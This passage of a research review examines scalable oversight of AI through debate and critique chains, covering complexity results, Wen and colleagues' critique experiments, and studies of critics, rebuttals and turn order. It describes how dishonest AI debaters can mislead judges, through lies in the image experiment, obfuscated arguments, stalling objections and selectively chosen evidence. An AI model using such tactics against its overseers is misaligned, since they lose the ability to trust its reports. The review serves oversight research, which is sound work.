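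A longer debate doesn't necessarily give the judge more to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of a debate the judge must inspect. In one of their protocols, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that step and the two inputs to it. For a computation with a million simple steps, that comes to about 23 bits, 20 of them for the pointer. The protocol has the same structure as an answer followed by a single critique, provided the answer shows all its working. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that any round the judge never consults can be deleted, because the honest speaker can imagine an arbitrary reply from the opponent and continue.

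### Bounded speakers and fallible judges

Nobody has proved that each level of the hierarchy is larger than the one below. Most theorists believe it, but if P equalled NP, the whole hierarchy would collapse to P. Even the claim that PSPACE is larger than P is unproved. The Karp–Lipton theorem shows that if polynomial-size circuits could solve every NP problem, all the higher levels would collapse into the second. A trained neural network is a circuit, so if a reasonably small one could play the first move perfectly on every NP problem, no fixed number of rounds would add anything beyond an answer and a critique.

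The assumption of perfect speakers is a bigger problem in practice. Barnes and Christiano note in *Debate update* that the PSPACE result and a later extension of it both relied on debaters with unlimited computing power. They had hoped that trained models would learn clever shortcuts and be able to spell out just the disputed parts for the judge. They came to think this was too optimistic, partly because human debaters kept producing obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments that are known to be wrong but whose faulty step neither side can locate. They conclude that if the honest debater has limited resources, the judge can essentially trust only what those resources are enough to verify. In the analogy, when the debaters are in P, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA.

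MA (Merlin–Arthur) is the class of problems for which Merlin sends a single message and Arthur, an efficient judge who can also toss coins, checks it with a small chance of error. The class is close to NP and lies within the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. On this reading, efficient debaters lose the extra problem-solving power that further rounds were supposed to provide, although those rounds could still save the judge time. Barnes and Christiano consider this a practical problem, because an expert can often be justifiably 90% confident in a claim without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

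*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) present newer protocols designed to keep the honest side's work manageable.

Judges are also less reliable than H, and strong speakers make this worse. Suppose a judge misjudges 1% of statements at random, and the last speaker can choose among 100 different closing statements. The chance that at least one would fool her is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If one would, a speaker who knows her well will find it. More rounds help only if the opponent gets a chance to expose the trick.

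Irving and colleagues saw both effects in their image experiment. The judge was a program trained to recognise a handwritten digit from six randomly chosen pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Two players who could see the whole image then each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels, using a search of 10,000 simulated continuations per move. The honest player won on 88.9% of images. Strong play therefore made a weak judge much more accurate, but it also let the liar win on the remaining 11%. Successful lies clustered around particular digits, such as passing off a 4 as a 9. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance, the honest player won on only 74.4% of images.

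A more recent result suggests that extra rounds help weak judges most. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the experimenters weakened their AI judge, expecting that a judge unable to solve the problems would rely more on what the debaters wrote. With the weakened judge, training with a critique and a rebuttal led to nearly the same accuracy as training with a critique alone did with the standard judge. Elasky and colleagues may have seen no gain from rebuttals because their judges could already work out enough on their own, but the two studies used different models and tasks.

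### When does debate favour the truth?

In the complexity analogy, the judge can always evaluate the final position correctly. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, by Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey, models a judge who knows only what the debaters have revealed so far. Both debaters know the true state of the world, answer at the same time and then take turns arguing. The game is zero-sum, and the winner's answer becomes the result. Kovařík and Carey call a debate ε-truth-promoting if optimal play never produces an answer further than ε from the truth, so with ε = 0 only correct answers win under optimal play.

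They then simplify the world to a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and ask a question whose answer is also a number between 0 and 1. On each turn, a debater reveals one feature. Lying about a feature is pointless, because the opponent can point it out and the judge can check. The judge starts with accurate probabilities for the possible worlds and updates them correctly on each revealed value, but she ignores that the debaters choose which features to reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to her final estimate wins. If her estimate is f̂ and the debaters' answers are a₁ and a₂, the first debater scores |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|.

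If the answer depends on at most N features, N rounds are enough, because the honest debater can reveal all of them without help. If it depends on N + 1, the judge's conclusion can be as wrong as possible. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all eleven of its bolts are perfect, which they are, but each debater has only ten turns. The honest debater reveals ten perfect bolts, and the opponent reveals only irrelevant features, such as the paint. If the judge believes perfect bolts are extremely rare, she still puts the chance that the bridge is safe near zero, although one more round would have convinced her completely.

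Other questions make her estimate useless until the end. If she wants to know whether the number of faulty bolts is odd or even, and each bolt is as likely to be faulty as not, she is still at 50% after seeing ten bolts. If faults are rare, she is confident after every turn, but switches to the opposite answer each time a debater reveals a faulty bolt. A dishonest debater can also stall by revealing an unlikely problem that an equally unlikely fix has already solved. The honest debater then has to spend a turn revealing the fix, or several turns if the fix has several parts. In a critique chain with short critiques and a fixed depth, one such objection could use up all the remaining levels.

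Debate does much better when each argument is independent evidence. The judge can then add up the arguments' strengths as log-odds, a scale on which 0 means 50% and each argument adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Suppose she starts at 0, the arguments in favour are worth 3, 2 and 1, and those against are worth 2.5 and 0.5. All the evidence together gives 6 − 3 = 3, or about 95%. If each side has two turns and plays its strongest arguments, she ends at 5 − 3 = 2, or about 88%. Speaking order makes no difference, and the error comes only from the argument worth 1, which the side in favour had no turn left to use.

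In this case, the judge can also stop early, which Irving and colleagues ruled out in general. If both sides make their strongest arguments first, no later argument can be stronger than the one just made. The judge can therefore end the debate without changing the result once the losing side couldn't catch up even if every remaining argument were that strong.

Debate can also get close to the truth before all the facts are revealed if some features matter much more than others. Kovařík and Carey consider a case in which each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the previous one, and each turn reveals one binary digit of one feature. After N rounds, the error is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where L limits how much the answer can vary and ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. The error is therefore at most L/16 after 16 rounds and about L/1000 after 100.

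These guarantees hold only if the judge has accurate starting odds and the debaters play optimally. Kovařík and Carey leave biased judges, weak debaters and collusion largely to future work. They suggest that debates would need fewer rounds if debaters could make broad claims and be held to them, as the players in the image experiment were held to the digit they had to name first.

In the log-odds example, an advocate in favour who had all four turns and no opponent would bring the judge to 6, or over 99%, while an advocate against would bring her to −3, or about 5%. A neutral critic who revealed facts at random would mislead the judge less systematically, because her assumption that nobody is selecting the evidence would then be correct. But such a critic could easily spend all four turns on minor facts such as the paint.

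## Does judging get easier higher up a critique chain?

The theorems about alternating turns assume speakers with opposed goals, so only experiments can show whether another neutral critic helps the judge. Wen and colleagues ran the most direct experiment. They reason that a critique is itself something produced, so if checking is easier than producing, checking a critique should be easier than writing one, and checking that check should be easier still. They compare the judge to a manager who evaluates her subordinates' assessments without going through all the details herself.

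### Human critics, level by level

The team recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, 22 of them from science and engineering and 10 from the liberal arts. Most had worked full-time labelling data. They answered five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions:

- English reading from CET-6, a test for Chinese university students that few of them had passed
- mathematics from the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam, limited to its easier questions
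- Chinese reading from the Gaokao
- reasoning questions from Kaogong, the national civil service exam
- visual puzzles from the civil service exam

The team assigned people to levels at random and had everyone work at several, so the higher levels didn't get better critics. Nobody could look anything up. Each question had a 20-minute limit, which the team enforced only through deadlines for whole batches.

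People wrote every level of the chains, which had the paired structure described earlier. Everyone answered the original question, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and recorded the time they took. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with average confidence and minutes in brackets.

| Questions | Response | Critique | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.11 (3.07; 18.4) | 58.13 (3.25; 17.0) | 60.94 (3.52; 15.8) | 67.19 (3.77; 14.2) |
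| Gaokao maths | 66.29 (3.20; 14.6) | 82.50 (3.86; 14.6) | 90.62 (3.98; 15.5) | 93.75 (4.03; 14.1) |
| Gaokao Chinese | 71.56 (3.82; 17.8) | 78.65 (4.03; 13.9) | 84.38 (4.08; 10.3) | not run |
| Visual puzzles | 65.00 (3.89; 16.7) | 75.00 (4.21; 16.0) | 79.69 (4.31; 15.0) | not run |
| Kaogong | 69.69 (3.83; 16.3) | 84.38 (4.03; 15.5) | 85.94 (4.03; 12.6) | not run |

Accuracy rises at every step on every task. Averaged over the five tasks, it is 64.3% for responses, 75.7% for critiques and 80.3% for critiques of critiques (C2s), so the gain shrinks from 11.4 points to 4.6. People also tended to work faster at higher levels, although they had more to read, except in maths, where a C2 took about a minute longer than a response.

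Confidence is weaker evidence that the task became easier. Someone who sees four other people agree on B will feel surer of B whether or not B is correct. The times also cover only the person at the top of the chain. On the English questions, the C2 author spent about 16 minutes, but the whole chain up to and including C2 took about 87 minutes of human work.

The experiment also doesn't directly test the hypothesis that people can tell a good critique from a bad one more easily than they can write one. The score at each level is for answering the exam question. A C2 author could get full marks by ignoring both critiques and solving the problem herself, or by accepting a bad critique that happened to support the right answer. The table shows that people answer better after reading more of other people's work, which is useful for oversight but could happen without the critiques being easy to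 judge.

### Spending the same effort on votes

More levels also take more labour, so Wen and colleagues included a baseline that controls for effort. One C2 requires five texts: two responses, two critiques and the C2 itself. The same effort could instead produce five separate responses, or two responses and three critiques of them. In either case, the most common answer wins, with ties broken at random. This assumes that every text takes equal effort, and the recorded times roughly support that. On the English questions, the C2 chain took about 87 minutes, two responses and three critiques took 88, and five responses took 92.

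| Questions | Vote of five responses | Vote of three critiques | One C2 | C2's lead over the critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 55.80 | 60.78 | 60.94 | 0.16 |
| Gaokao maths | 81.81 | 86.61 | 90.62 | 4.01 |
| Gaokao Chinese | 79.69 | 84.38 | 84.38 | 0.00 |
| Visual puzzles | 78.12 | 77.08 | 79.69 | 2.61 |
| Kaogong | 83.59 | 84.90 | 85.94 | 1.04 |

The average lead is 1.56 points, or one question per 64-question task (five out of 320 in total). About two thirds of the second level's apparent benefit disappears once the first level gets the same amount of work.

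C2's combined lead of five questions could easily be luck. If C2 and a vote of critiques were equally good, each question that only one of them got right would be equally likely to favour either. Six such questions would all favour the same side about 3% of the time, and five would do so about 6% of the time. To pass the usual 5% threshold on a single task, C2 would therefore need to lead by at least six questions. Its biggest lead, in maths, is fewer than three questions. The combined lead of five would fall short even if the vote never got a question right that C2 got wrong.

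The second level may still help. C2 came out level or ahead on all five tasks, and the study was too small to reliably detect a difference of this size. If one method is right and the other wrong on a tenth of questions, a study would need about 3,200 questions, ten times as many as this one used, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 1.56 points.

The evidence for the first level is stronger. A single critique needs three texts and averages 75.7%, while a vote of five responses averages 75.8%. So one person who reads two attempts and picks one, or rejects both, does about as well as five people voting without seeing each other's work.

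The team also compared each level with "naive voting", which gives one vote to every response and critique below that level. C2 beats naive voting by 3 to 9 points on each task, and the team concludes that critics contribute new insight and don't just follow the consensus. But naive voting is an easy baseline to beat, because it counts the weaker responses as heavily as the critiques. The vote of three critiques also beats it on every task. Naive voting is even easier to beat at the first level, where two responses either agree or tie, so a vote between them is about as accurate as a single response (66.41% against 66.29% in maths).

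C3 does somewhat better against its equal-effort baselines, although the team tried it on only two tasks. A C3 requires seven texts.

| Seven texts spent on | English reading | Gaokao maths |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of seven responses | 57.03 | 85.94 |
| Vote of five critiques | 63.28 | 88.28 |
| Vote of three C2s | 63.02 | 91.15 |
| One C3 | 67.19 | 93.75 |

C3 beats the best vote by 3.91 points in English and 2.60 in maths, or about four questions out of 128 in total. It beats the vote of five critiques alone by six questions, but even that lead would pass the 5% threshold only if C3 got every question right that the vote did, which is unlikely. In English, the vote of C2s also did slightly worse than the vote of critiques, so accuracy didn't rise steadily with each level once effort was equal. The C3 result is the study's best evidence for the recursive claim and is worth retesting with a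 few thousand questions.

### People judging AI-written chains

To test the chain on models that outperformed the people judging them, the team gave the same annotators harder questions: the last two multiple-choice problems from Gaokao maths papers and reading questions from TEM-4, a test for English majors. The 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model wrote every level except the top one, which a person then wrote.

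| Questions and model | Model's responses | Person alone | Person's critique | Person's C2 | Person's C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 7B | 46.09 | 43.75 | 53.12 | 56.25 | 54.69 |
| Maths, 72B | 63.28 | 43.75 | 68.75 | 70.31 | 65.62 |
| English, 7B | 52.34 | 34.38 | 59.38 | 67.19 | 64.06 |
| English, 72B | 65.62 | 34.38 | 67.19 | 64.06 | 71.88 |

Wen and colleagues compare each human score with the model's score one level down. People score higher in 10 of 12 comparisons, by up to 8.59 points. This is encouraging, because someone who copied one of the texts she was given would, on average, only match the model's score.

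Part of the improvement still comes from deferring to the model. People's accuracy in English rose from 34.38% to 67.19% after they read the 72B model's responses, but those responses were already 65.62% accurate. Out of 64 questions, people answered only one more correctly than the model did.

When people and the model worked at the same level and had read the same kind of material, people beat the model's critiques and C2s by 5.5 to 7 points in all four maths comparisons. In English, people won two comparisons and lost two, and the average difference was close to zero. So the human judge added something in maths that another sample from the model would not have, while in English another sample would have served about as well. The paper reports no equal-effort vote for this experiment, so it is unclear whether people also beat a majority vote of the model's responses.

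Judging got little easier higher up the chain. Average accuracy across the four settings was 62.1% for critiques, 64.5% for C2s and 64.1% for C3s, and it fell from C2 to C3 in three of the four. The judge's confidence also fell from C2 to C3 in three settings, including English with the 72B model, the only setting where accuracy rose. A designer who stopped when confidence fell would have stopped too early there.

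The choice of questions limits what these results show about oversight. The team removed any question that the models always or never got right, because the responses to it would all look alike. That makes sense for comparing levels, but it excludes the questions a model always gets wrong, where its supervisor most needs help. On such a question, the judge would see two wrong responses, perhaps followed by critiques that endorse them. In the filtered set, the model sometimes found the right answer, so the judge could often choose between a right response and a wrong one. In the team's own tests of AI critics, accuracy collapsed when both responses were wrong.

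### Models judging their own chains

In the last experiment, a single model wrote every level of the chain. The team tested models on competition maths (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), a broad exam (MMLU-Pro) and yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ), and averaged the results over ten runs. Critiques, C2s and C3s mostly failed to improve on the accuracy of the first response.

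The results look better on hard questions, which the team defined as those the model got right at least once but less than 70% of the time in ten tries. These are the average scores for the two models they examined in detail, with all five datasets weighted equally:

| Model | Response | Critique | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 24.2 | 31.2 | 29.2 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 28.0 | 32.1 | 31.7 | 32.8 |

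Even here, nearly all the improvement comes from the first critique. C2 scored below the first critique in seven of the ten pairings of model and dataset, and C3 scored above it in only five. Wen and colleagues see some promise in Qwen's results, which improved at every level on maths and MMLU-Pro.

Selecting hard questions also exaggerates the benefit. It leaves out the questions a model usually gets right, where a critic can do harm by leading the model to abandon a correct answer. Accuracy on the remaining questions is easy to improve. On Gemma's hard BoolQ questions, the first responses were right 31.36% of the time, while random guessing would score 50%. This could explain why critics look useful on hard questions but not on the full datasets.

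Both models are small and date from 2024, and the team had not trained them to critique. Their results are therefore weak evidence about what current models could do in the same role, especially if trained for it.

### Why would a higher level help?

Wen and colleagues suggest three reasons why people did better at higher levels. Higher critiques may shift attention from details to general principles of evaluation, which keeps the task manageable even as the text gets longer. Each level may organise the material for the next, so critics don't start from nothing. And people may be better at comparing two texts than at judging one alone, as research on comparative judgment in education suggests.

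A simpler explanation is that each level pools more independent attempts. A response is one person's attempt, while a critic can draw on three, her own and two from other people. A C2 author has five and a C3 author has seven. Suppose each person is right two thirds of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. A majority of three would be right 74% of the time, a majority of five 79% and a majority of seven 83%. Accuracy would therefore rise at every level even if the critics only counted votes.

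Counting votes can't be the full explanation, because one C2 beats a vote of five responses by 4.5 points on average. People evidently gain something from reading each other's reasoning. But a vote of three critiques comes close to a C2, which suggests that having several people read and compare the responses matters much more than whether the last of them also reads critiques.

This pattern fits the comparison explanation reasonably well, because critics at the first level already have two texts to compare. If comparison is the main reason for the gain, a chain that starts from one response, such as the one about the averaging function, would lose much of that gain. The idea that critiques organise the material fits the time people took, particularly in Chinese reading, where they needed 10 minutes for a C2 and nearly 18 for a response. The idea that higher levels are more abstract has the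 least support. If it were right, a C2 should clearly beat the same amount of work at the first level, but it led by one question per task.

Pooling could also explain why a chain written by a single model gained so little. The 32 annotators had different backgrounds, so a liberal arts graduate stuck on a maths problem might read a response by an engineer. A model that reads its own earlier work is likely to repeat any misunderstanding in it. Wen and colleagues recommend keeping AI critiques diverse, for instance by using several models. However, the models may have been bad critics, and the experiment doesn't separate this from a lack of diversity.

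A follow-up study could distinguish between the explanations by giving every judge four texts. One group would read two responses and two critiques, and another would read four independent responses. If levels matter in themselves, the first group should do better. A third group could read two responses and an exchange between the two writers, each rewarded for winning. Wen and colleagues had no such debate condition, so we can't tell from their results whether a neutral C2 helps a judge more or less than an opponent's rebuttal.

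### Later evidence on critics and depth

Work since then has mostly tested parts of the claim. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) examines the first step, whether checking an answer is easier than producing one. Its method relies on models to find errors in each other's answers. It compared eight models with GPT-5.4, a much stronger model used as a stand-in for the truth. The eight models answered between 16% and 99% of questions correctly, but their verdicts on critiques matched GPT-5.4's between 88% and 96% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of questions correctly and still agreed with GPT-5.4 on 95.3% of critiques.

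The agreement rate measures verdicts directly, unlike the exam scores in the human study. But a model can score high without checking anything. If 95% of the items deserved the same verdict, a model that always gave that verdict would agree 95% of the time. One of the weakest models scored near the top of the range, which is a reason to suspect that something like this happened. Separate agreement rates for valid and invalid objections would show whether it did.

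Other studies support using a different model as the critic. The AI news site The Decoder reports on RealCritic, a test that scores critiques by whether they lead to a corrected answer. Most models got worse when they criticised their own work, though OpenAI's o1-mini usually improved. All of them improved when they criticised each other's work. *RefCritic* (2025) compares self-critique with a majority vote on problems from AIME 2025, an American maths competition. Self-critique gained little over the vote and sometimes did worse, even with strong reasoning models. A separately trained critic with 14 billion parameters did better in nearly all settings. With 32 samples, it raised the accuracy of the larger model QwQ by 1.5 percentage points over voting and by 1.1 over QwQ's own critiques. The benefit is consistent across models but small, since 1.5 points is less than half a problem on a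 30-problem contest.

These results fit the pooling explanation, because another model makes different errors. At least for *RefCritic*, they also fit the more ordinary explanation that a model trained to criticise does it better.

Extra effort can also go into more critiques at the same level. *DeepCritic* (2025) tested several critic models on judging mathematical solutions and found that a majority vote of eight critiques improved on a single critique for every model. The experiments didn't include a C2, so they can't show whether more critiques work better than more levels. But the result is consistent with the human data, where a vote of three critiques came within about one question of a C2 on four of the five tasks. A designer limited to five texts per question would lose little by stopping at the first level, and the critics could all work at the same time.

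The most direct recent evidence on the number of rounds comes from *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026), which studies a system of several AI agents that generate hypotheses. The experimenters kept the opening hypotheses fixed, ran the rest of the process with zero, one or five rounds of critique, and had an AI judge compare the results without knowing how many rounds each had. Going from no critique to one round increased the divergence between outputs by 34.5 percentage points beyond the variation between repeated runs. Going from one round to five added only 1.3 points. Across three configurations of the judge, the first-round increase ranged from 34.5 to 37.3 points.

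These figures measure how much critique changed the hypotheses, not whether it improved them, and they come from only four problems. A fifth round could still fix a rare but serious mistake without changing the average much. Repeated runs did not diverge without critique, but with one round, two runs from the same starting point diverged by 58% to 76%. A designer comparing a three-level chain with a two-level chain therefore needs to run each several times, because the results of single runs could differ as much because of chance as because of depth.

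## Do debate and rebuttals improve the judge's verdict?

An opponent often improves the judge's verdict, especially when the speakers have information that the judge lacks. Experiments haven't shown that letting the speakers reply to each other improves it further, but few of them used strictly alternating turns. These experiments therefore don't settle whether an opponent's rebuttal helps a judge more than a neutral C2 does, which Wen and colleagues didn't test.

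### From hidden texts to visible problems

In the earliest debate experiments with people, one or two turns of argument about a long text didn't significantly improve judges' answers to questions about it, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when strong human debaters argued about a story the judge couldn't read, but not when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

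The following year, Khan and colleagues found that AI debaters could help judges choose the correct answer. The debaters could read a science-fiction story, while the judges saw only the question, two candidate answers and the debate. The debaters could quote the story, and a tool marked every quote that matched the text.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
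| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Consultancy had the same 900-word limit and quoting tool, so the judges in debate didn't do better simply by reading more. The team also made the speakers more persuasive, for instance by having another model pick the most convincing of up to 16 drafts. This made judges more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy. A well-chosen quote for the wrong answer is less likely to mislead the judge when an opponent is looking for one that contradicts it. Without an opponent, the consultant controls what the judge sees. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* attributes many of the judges' errors in Michael and colleagues' consultancies to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

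Much of debate's benefit depends on hiding the text from the judge. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of the gain comes from giving her evidence rather than helping her check an argument. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* extended the test to nine tasks with 128 questions each, including maths, code, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. On the tasks with hidden text, it also beat judges answering alone, although judges who could read the text did better still. On the other tasks, debate gave judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

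### Why a forced consultant flatters debate

Most of these results compare debate with a consultant assigned the wrong answer half the time. Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge believes whatever it tells her when it is her only adviser. She is right about 50 times if the experimenters assign the model's answers by coin toss, and 75 times if the model argues for its own answers, which is called open consultancy. A debate that gets her to 65 beats assigned consultancy by about 15 points and loses to open consultancy by 10, with the same model and judge.

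The assigned version is still useful as a worst case, but it doesn't tell a developer whether debate is better than an ordinary assistant.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* also tested versions in which the model chose its own answer. In open consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In open debate, one debater chose its answer and the other had to oppose it. Compared with open consultancy, the judge did slightly worse when the chosen answer was right and much better when it was wrong. This tradeoff is worthwhile if the judge's verdicts will be used as a reward, because a judge that finds right and wrong answers equally convincing can't train a model to prefer the right ones.

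### A critic for code and grid puzzles

Elasky and colleagues made the comparison harder for debate in two ways. They used open consultancy as the baseline, and they let the judge see the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the judge was limited by skill rather than by missing information.

The code task consisted of 976 competitive-programming problems from the CodeContests+ dataset. The logic task was the 120-problem evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, where a solver must work out the rule that transforms example grids and apply it to a new grid. In each pairing, the stronger model proposed an answer and, as critic, agreed or disagreed with it. The weaker model judged whether the answer was correct.

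They scored the judge by macro-F1, which requires a short explanation. For the verdict "correct", count the right answers the judge accepts (TP), the wrong answers she accepts (FP) and the right answers she rejects (FN). Then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The F1 for the verdict "incorrect" works the same way, starting from the wrong answers she rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 75 of 100 answers are right and the judge accepts everything, her accuracy is 75%, but her F1 scores are 0.86 and 0, so her macro-F1 is 0.43. If she accepts 65 of the right answers and rejects 15 of the wrong ones, her accuracy rises by 5 points, to 80%, while her macro-F1 rises to 0.73. A judge who accepts almost everything, which is a real danger when most answers are right, therefore scores poorly on macro-F1.

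| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Change from consultancy to debate, in macro-F1 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 |
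| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 |

The three large gains are statistically significant, and the two small changes aren't (p = 0.23 and 0.93). With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points, because the consultancy judge did better while the debate judge did about the same. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the safer estimate, which puts the gains between about 7 and 16 points. On the code problems, adding a second independent consultant didn't close the gap, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the result. Elasky and colleagues didn't run that control on the logic task, leaving it to later work.

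A judge's macro-F1 can rise just because it accepts fewer answers, even if it gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If half the answers are right, a judge that accepts 90% of answers at random scores about 0.40, while one that accepts 50% at random scores 0.50. Debate could in principle raise scores this way, but judges would then also reject more right answers, and mostly they didn't. In the three pairings that gained, the rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the rate of rejecting right answers stayed roughly flat.

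The judge's verdicts improved because the critic gave her something specific to check. On a code problem, the critic could offer an input that broke the program, such as the empty list that broke the averaging function. On a grid puzzle, it could point to a cell that didn't fit the proposed rule. A consultant's explanation helped the judge recognise right answers but also made her more likely to accept wrong ones.

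### When does a critic help?

The gap between what the two models could solve alone doesn't explain which pairings gained. Qwen3.5-122B's solve rate was 8.5 percentage points higher than its judge's, and it helped the judge a great deal, while Qwen3.5-35B's was 13.2 points higher than its judge's, and it didn't help at all.

The premise that checking is easier than producing does not explain why debate helps in some pairings of models and not in others. Every stronger model was better at classifying answers (76–91% accuracy) than at solving the problems (60–74%), including in the pairings where debate did not help the judge. A critic can be much better at checking than at solving and still not help a judge that checks equally well.

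Elasky and colleagues found that the pairings that gained from a critic differed from the others in two ways. First, the critic classified answers better than the judge did when the judge saw only the problem and the answer. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge by this measure, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. Second, the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. To measure this, the team reviewed judges' written reasoning and recorded how often a correct verdict rested on the judge's own derivation. In the pairings that gained, 91–100% of the reviewed correct verdicts did so after a critic had spoken. For the gpt-oss judge, the rate fell from 67–82% in consultancy to 16–31% with a critic, and for the smallest Qwen judge it fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. Those judges summarised what the speakers had said and stopped checking the problem.

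Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so the results can't show whether either condition would be enough alone, or whether both reflect more capable models. Elasky and colleagues call the pattern a hypothesis, but it suggests an easy audit to run before relying on a critic. The audit would compare the critic's verdicts with the judge's on answers whose correctness is known, and examine the judge's reasoning to see whether the judge checks objections or repeats them.

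It is unclear what the judge contributes. In the pairings that gained, the judge's score ended within 3 points of the critic's own, which could result from careful checking or from copying the verdict of a better classifier. These two behaviours produce different results only when the critic is wrong, and the reviewed rates above cover only correct verdicts. The experiment also gave the critic no reason to lie. In all five pairings, the critic and the judge were models from the same developer, so they may share blind spots, and a judge from another family might catch different mistakes.

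The experiment is also less of a debate than its name suggests. Elasky and colleagues describe the critic as closer to a verifier than an advocate, since it could agree with the proposer. A first-order critic in a one-sided critique chain can do the same, so their main result supports a one-level critique chain at least as well as it supports debate between opponents.

### What did the rebuttals add?

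The judges in the study by Elasky and colleagues did about as well without rebuttals. In every pairing where debate helped, the judges' macro-F1 scores with and without rebuttals were statistically indistinguishable, and their verdicts matched on 94–99% of problems. Even if every changed verdict had gone in the same direction, accuracy would have differed by at most 6 percentage points.

The critics' mistakes suggest a reason for the null result. A proposer's rebuttal is useful when the critic has attacked a right answer, but these critics seldom invented objections. Most of their mistakes were agreeing with wrong answers, especially on the grid puzzles, and in those cases extra rounds gave the judge two speakers defending the same error. The result may therefore reflect this type of critic more than rebuttals in general. A critic who must always attack would raise many more false objections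 and give the proposer more to refute.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* reports a result less favourable to debate. It compared debate with a baseline called double consultancy, in which the two AI advisers each wrote five turns of argument independently and the judge read both. Judges averaged 57.0% accuracy after double consultancy and 49.2% after five turns of debate. Reading two independent cases seems to have helped judges more than reading a debate.

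The results varied widely around the average. Debate was ahead in 4 of the 12 combinations of questions, advisers and judge. It did worst on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, where it trailed by 12 to 24 points in all four combinations. The paper suggests that for very complex tasks, the effort of following a multi-turn exchange may outweigh its benefits. The judges in this comparison were small models (GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B), so stronger judges might do better.

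Neither experiment settles what alternating turns add, because the speakers wrote simultaneously in both. Suppose Bob withdraws a weak objection in round two and raises a better one. Alice, writing at the same time, uses her speech to refute the objection he has dropped. If the debate ends there, the judge never sees a reply to the better one. With alternating turns, Alice would have read Bob's new objection before writing her speech. The judge could then weigh her direct answer to it, or notice that she had none.

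### Turn order and the number of rounds

Several other experiments varied the format, mostly with small effects. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* reports null results for extra turns and for alternating speeches. Letting the judge ask questions between rounds also doesn't seem to matter much. Preliminary tests by Elasky and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on accuracy, which they describe as consistent with the results of Khan and colleagues.

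Format can still affect who wins. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* rated debaters by Elo, the chess rating system based on players' results against each other. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did about equally well whether both sides wrote at once or took turns. GPT-4o did considerably better when both sides wrote at once, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when they took turns. The overall ranking was much the same in both formats. The questions were subjective, so these ratings measure persuasion and can't show which format brings judges closer to the truth.

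Simultaneous speeches remove the last speaker's advantage, but a judge may still give more weight to whatever she reads first or last. Khan and colleagues therefore had AI judges read each transcript twice, with the order of the debaters swapped the second time.

Speaking order can affect the verdict more than anything the debaters write. In the human experiment in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, order had the largest effect in debates without a planted bias, where judges were right 75% of the time when the correct side went first and 32% when it went second. These figures come from only 72 judgments, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance. If the two orders were about equally common, overall accuracy was around 54%, barely better than guessing. Randomising the order would stop either side from benefiting on average, but it wouldn't make those judges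 better at recognising the truth.

A similar pattern appears in group discussions without a judge. *When Order Matters* (2026) had one strong model and two weak ones discuss a question in sequence and then took the majority answer. When the strong model went first rather than last, the groups were more accurate and it had more influence on the final answer.

Critique chains normally present the answer first, so a judge who favours what she reads first gives the answer an advantage, whether or not it is right. Showing some judges the critique before the answer would be an easy way to measure this effect.

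### Do people benefit more than AI judges?

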